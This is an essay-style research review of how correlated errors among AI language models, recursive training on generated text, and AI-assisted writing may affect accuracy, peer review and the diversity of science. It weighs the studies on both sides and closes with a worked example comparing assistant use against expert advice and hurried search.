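Shared errors limit how much a vote among models can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

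*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does compare models with people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. The most strongly correlated pair of models, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

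When all nine models agreed, their answer still differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Counting these disagreements as errors favours the human panels, which Kohli simulated from the same annotators' answers. On an ambiguous sentence, the models' answer may also have been reasonable.

Spiro's own measurement of the correlation is the highest. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). However, this overstates how alike the forecasters are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). For example, two people who give 50% to every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated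 errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake.

There is less evidence about longer, open-ended text. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that models form an "artificial hivemind" because they give similar answers to creative prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the published evidence does not establish this. Jiang and colleagues had counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded it. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models give some answers more often than others. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it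 to a river.

For research summaries, the direction of the errors matters more than their correlation. Most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested tended to overgeneralise, so a reader who compares three such summaries may take their agreement as confirmation. People overgeneralise too, but the expert summarisers in that test did it much less than the models.

### Whether anyone corrects the errors

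Experiments on individual readers mostly support the third premise, since people without feedback relied as much on an adviser that was always wrong as on one that was always right. But science also depends on editors and reviewers, who screen papers partly by the quality of the writing.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested that sign in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts and compared authors who had started using it with similar authors who had not. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest, at up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

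The researchers then measured the complexity of each paper's writing by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have passed peer review and been published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, polish became useless as evidence once everyone had a model, but in these AI-assisted papers it was a mild warning sign.

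These findings don't show that AI caused the changes. The researchers dated adoption from an author's first paper with signs of AI, and authors are more likely to produce such a paper when they are writing a lot anyway. Preprints posted in early 2024 also had little time to be published. But if output did rise by a third or more, the number of errors would rise by as much even if each paper were as accurate as before, and reviewers would have one less clue for finding them.

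Spiro looked for AI models' errors in human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users predict events, and did not detect any. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the actual outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for that, the models' separate influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared human forecasts from early 2023 with model predictions from 2025, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models.

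The result would not generalise far in any case. Metaculus users find out whether they were right, and as a group they forecast much better than any of the three models. Few people who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject have either advantage.

### Errors that return through training data

Developers train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes much text written by older models. Shumailov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, 2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

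Researchers later questioned whether this resembles what developers do, since developers keep their old data. To see why keeping it matters, suppose a "model" is just an estimate of people's average height, made from *n* measurements. It generates *n* artificial measurements, and the next model estimates the average from those alone. Each generation adds a new sampling error as large as the first, so after ten generations the variance is ten times the original.

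Now suppose that each generation uses all the data so far, real and artificial. The new batch is half the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original. After ten generations it is 1.55 times the original, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times. That limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred when artificial data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it.

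*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) was more pessimistic. It found that, with the total amount of data held fixed, replacing some real data with artificial data generally did lasting harm unless the artificial share shrank towards zero. The disagreement is partly over what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions, which *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) sorts out. The strictest counts any loss compared with real data alone as collapse, while others require the errors to keep growing. The variance of the height estimate with accumulated data levels off at 1.64 times the original, so the estimate has collapsed under the strictest definition but not under those that require growing errors.

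Neither result settles whether later models will repeat particular false claims. A model can avoid collapse and still learn a falsehood that many web pages repeat, because keeping the old data does not remove the new errors. Once several papers have copied an invented title, the title is no longer rare, and a model could learn it instead of having to guess. Errors could plausibly become entrenched this way, but the studies of collapse did not measure this, and developers' data filtering may prevent some of it.

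### Narrower science without false statements

Even a model that never made a factual error could harm collective knowledge, according to Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They warn of a future in which scientists "produce more but understand less", and describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand something because a model predicts it well.
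- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are testing every reasonable hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity:** they think a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The second illusion is associated with what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing, where one way of doing research crowds out the others. They compare it to planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Something similar happened in social science before language models, when online studies became popular. Researchers used questionnaires more and observed behavior less, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

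Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who accept reliable answers without learning the reasons for them hold true beliefs they cannot defend, and that if enough people do this, a society loses some of its ability to evaluate claims. But people have always had to take most of what they know from others, so the harm depends on whether enough specialists still learn the reasons.

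Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to work out when uniform advice does harm. Each simulated research team makes a series of yes-or-no choices about its methods, and the value of one choice can depend on the others. Teams improve by experimenting, copying more successful neighbours or asking an AI, which can advise on only some of the choices.

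In the simulation, an AI that gave every team the same advice helped only if teams used it moderately and the part of the problem it advised on was largely separate from the rest. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar, mediocre strategies. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions. Because the simulation assumes the AI's advice is competent, the results support Messeri and Crockett's point that accuracy alone is not enough, but they cannot show how common the harmful conditions are.

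Data on actual papers show little narrowing so far. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much vocabulary random pairs of papers shared. Topics stayed about as diverse in physics and mathematics. In computer science they had been converging since well before 2022, and an apparent narrowing in the life and health sciences came largely from standard phrases about licences and authors' roles. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across more fields after 2022, though those whose writing showed the most signs of AI were already more adventurous before then. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who reached arXiv through Microsoft's Bing opened 26% more books after Bing gained an AI chat in February 2023, relative to people who came from Google.

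These studies are good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics. They provide less evidence about methods, which were Messeri and Crockett's main concern, since a hundred papers on a hundred subjects could all use the same kind of analysis. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden raise a different worry about topics in *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, arguing that social scientists are crowding into the study of AI itself.

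### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that generative AI would do little to increase the harm from misinformation, even if it made false content more plentiful or more convincing. They reasoned that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people saw little of it because they preferred mainstream sources. Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

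This argument is persuasive about propaganda, which has to compete for attention. It is less persuasive about an assistant's mistakes, because the user asked for the answer and is already paying attention. The assistant may also take the place of the reliable mainstream source the user would otherwise have looked for.

Models can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. A well-directed model can therefore do a great deal of good on subjects with plenty of public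 evidence. But Jones and colleagues' advisers often talked people out of right answers, which shows that the same persuasiveness can also mislead.

Models can also find errors in published research. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and miscalculations, in papers from leading AI conferences. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). Most were minor, but reviewers had missed them all. A cheap check that catches such errors weakens the third premise, because someone or something would now be correcting them.

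Shared errors limit what such checks can catch. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A model is therefore better at catching human errors than another model's. It is also better at finding wrong sums than overstated conclusions, which were among the errors models had most trouble spotting in citations.

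### Compared with what?

Whether an assistant's errors leave people worse informed depends on what they would have done without it. Models often do worse than careful experts, as the summaries of clinical articles showed. It is less clear whether they do worse than hurried people, since medical authors often misquoted their sources long before they had AI. Someone with no other source may gain from an assistant that is usually right, unless a wrong answer is worse than none, as it can be with a drug dose.

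Suppose 100 people have a question. Without an assistant, 20 would ask an expert who is wrong 2% of the time, 50 would search in a hurry and be wrong 15% of the time, and 30 would give up. On average, about 62 people would get a right answer and 8 a wrong one. If all 100 instead asked an assistant that is wrong 8% of the time, 92 would get a right answer and 8 a wrong one, which is 30 more right answers with the same number of false beliefs.

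These averages over many questions don't show the harm. Without the assistant, most people who had an answer to a given question would usually be right, and they could correct the others. With it, everyone may have the same wrong answer on 8 questions in every 100. If even a few of the 20 people who would have asked an expert still did so, they could dispute those wrong answers, and the other 80 people would lose little.
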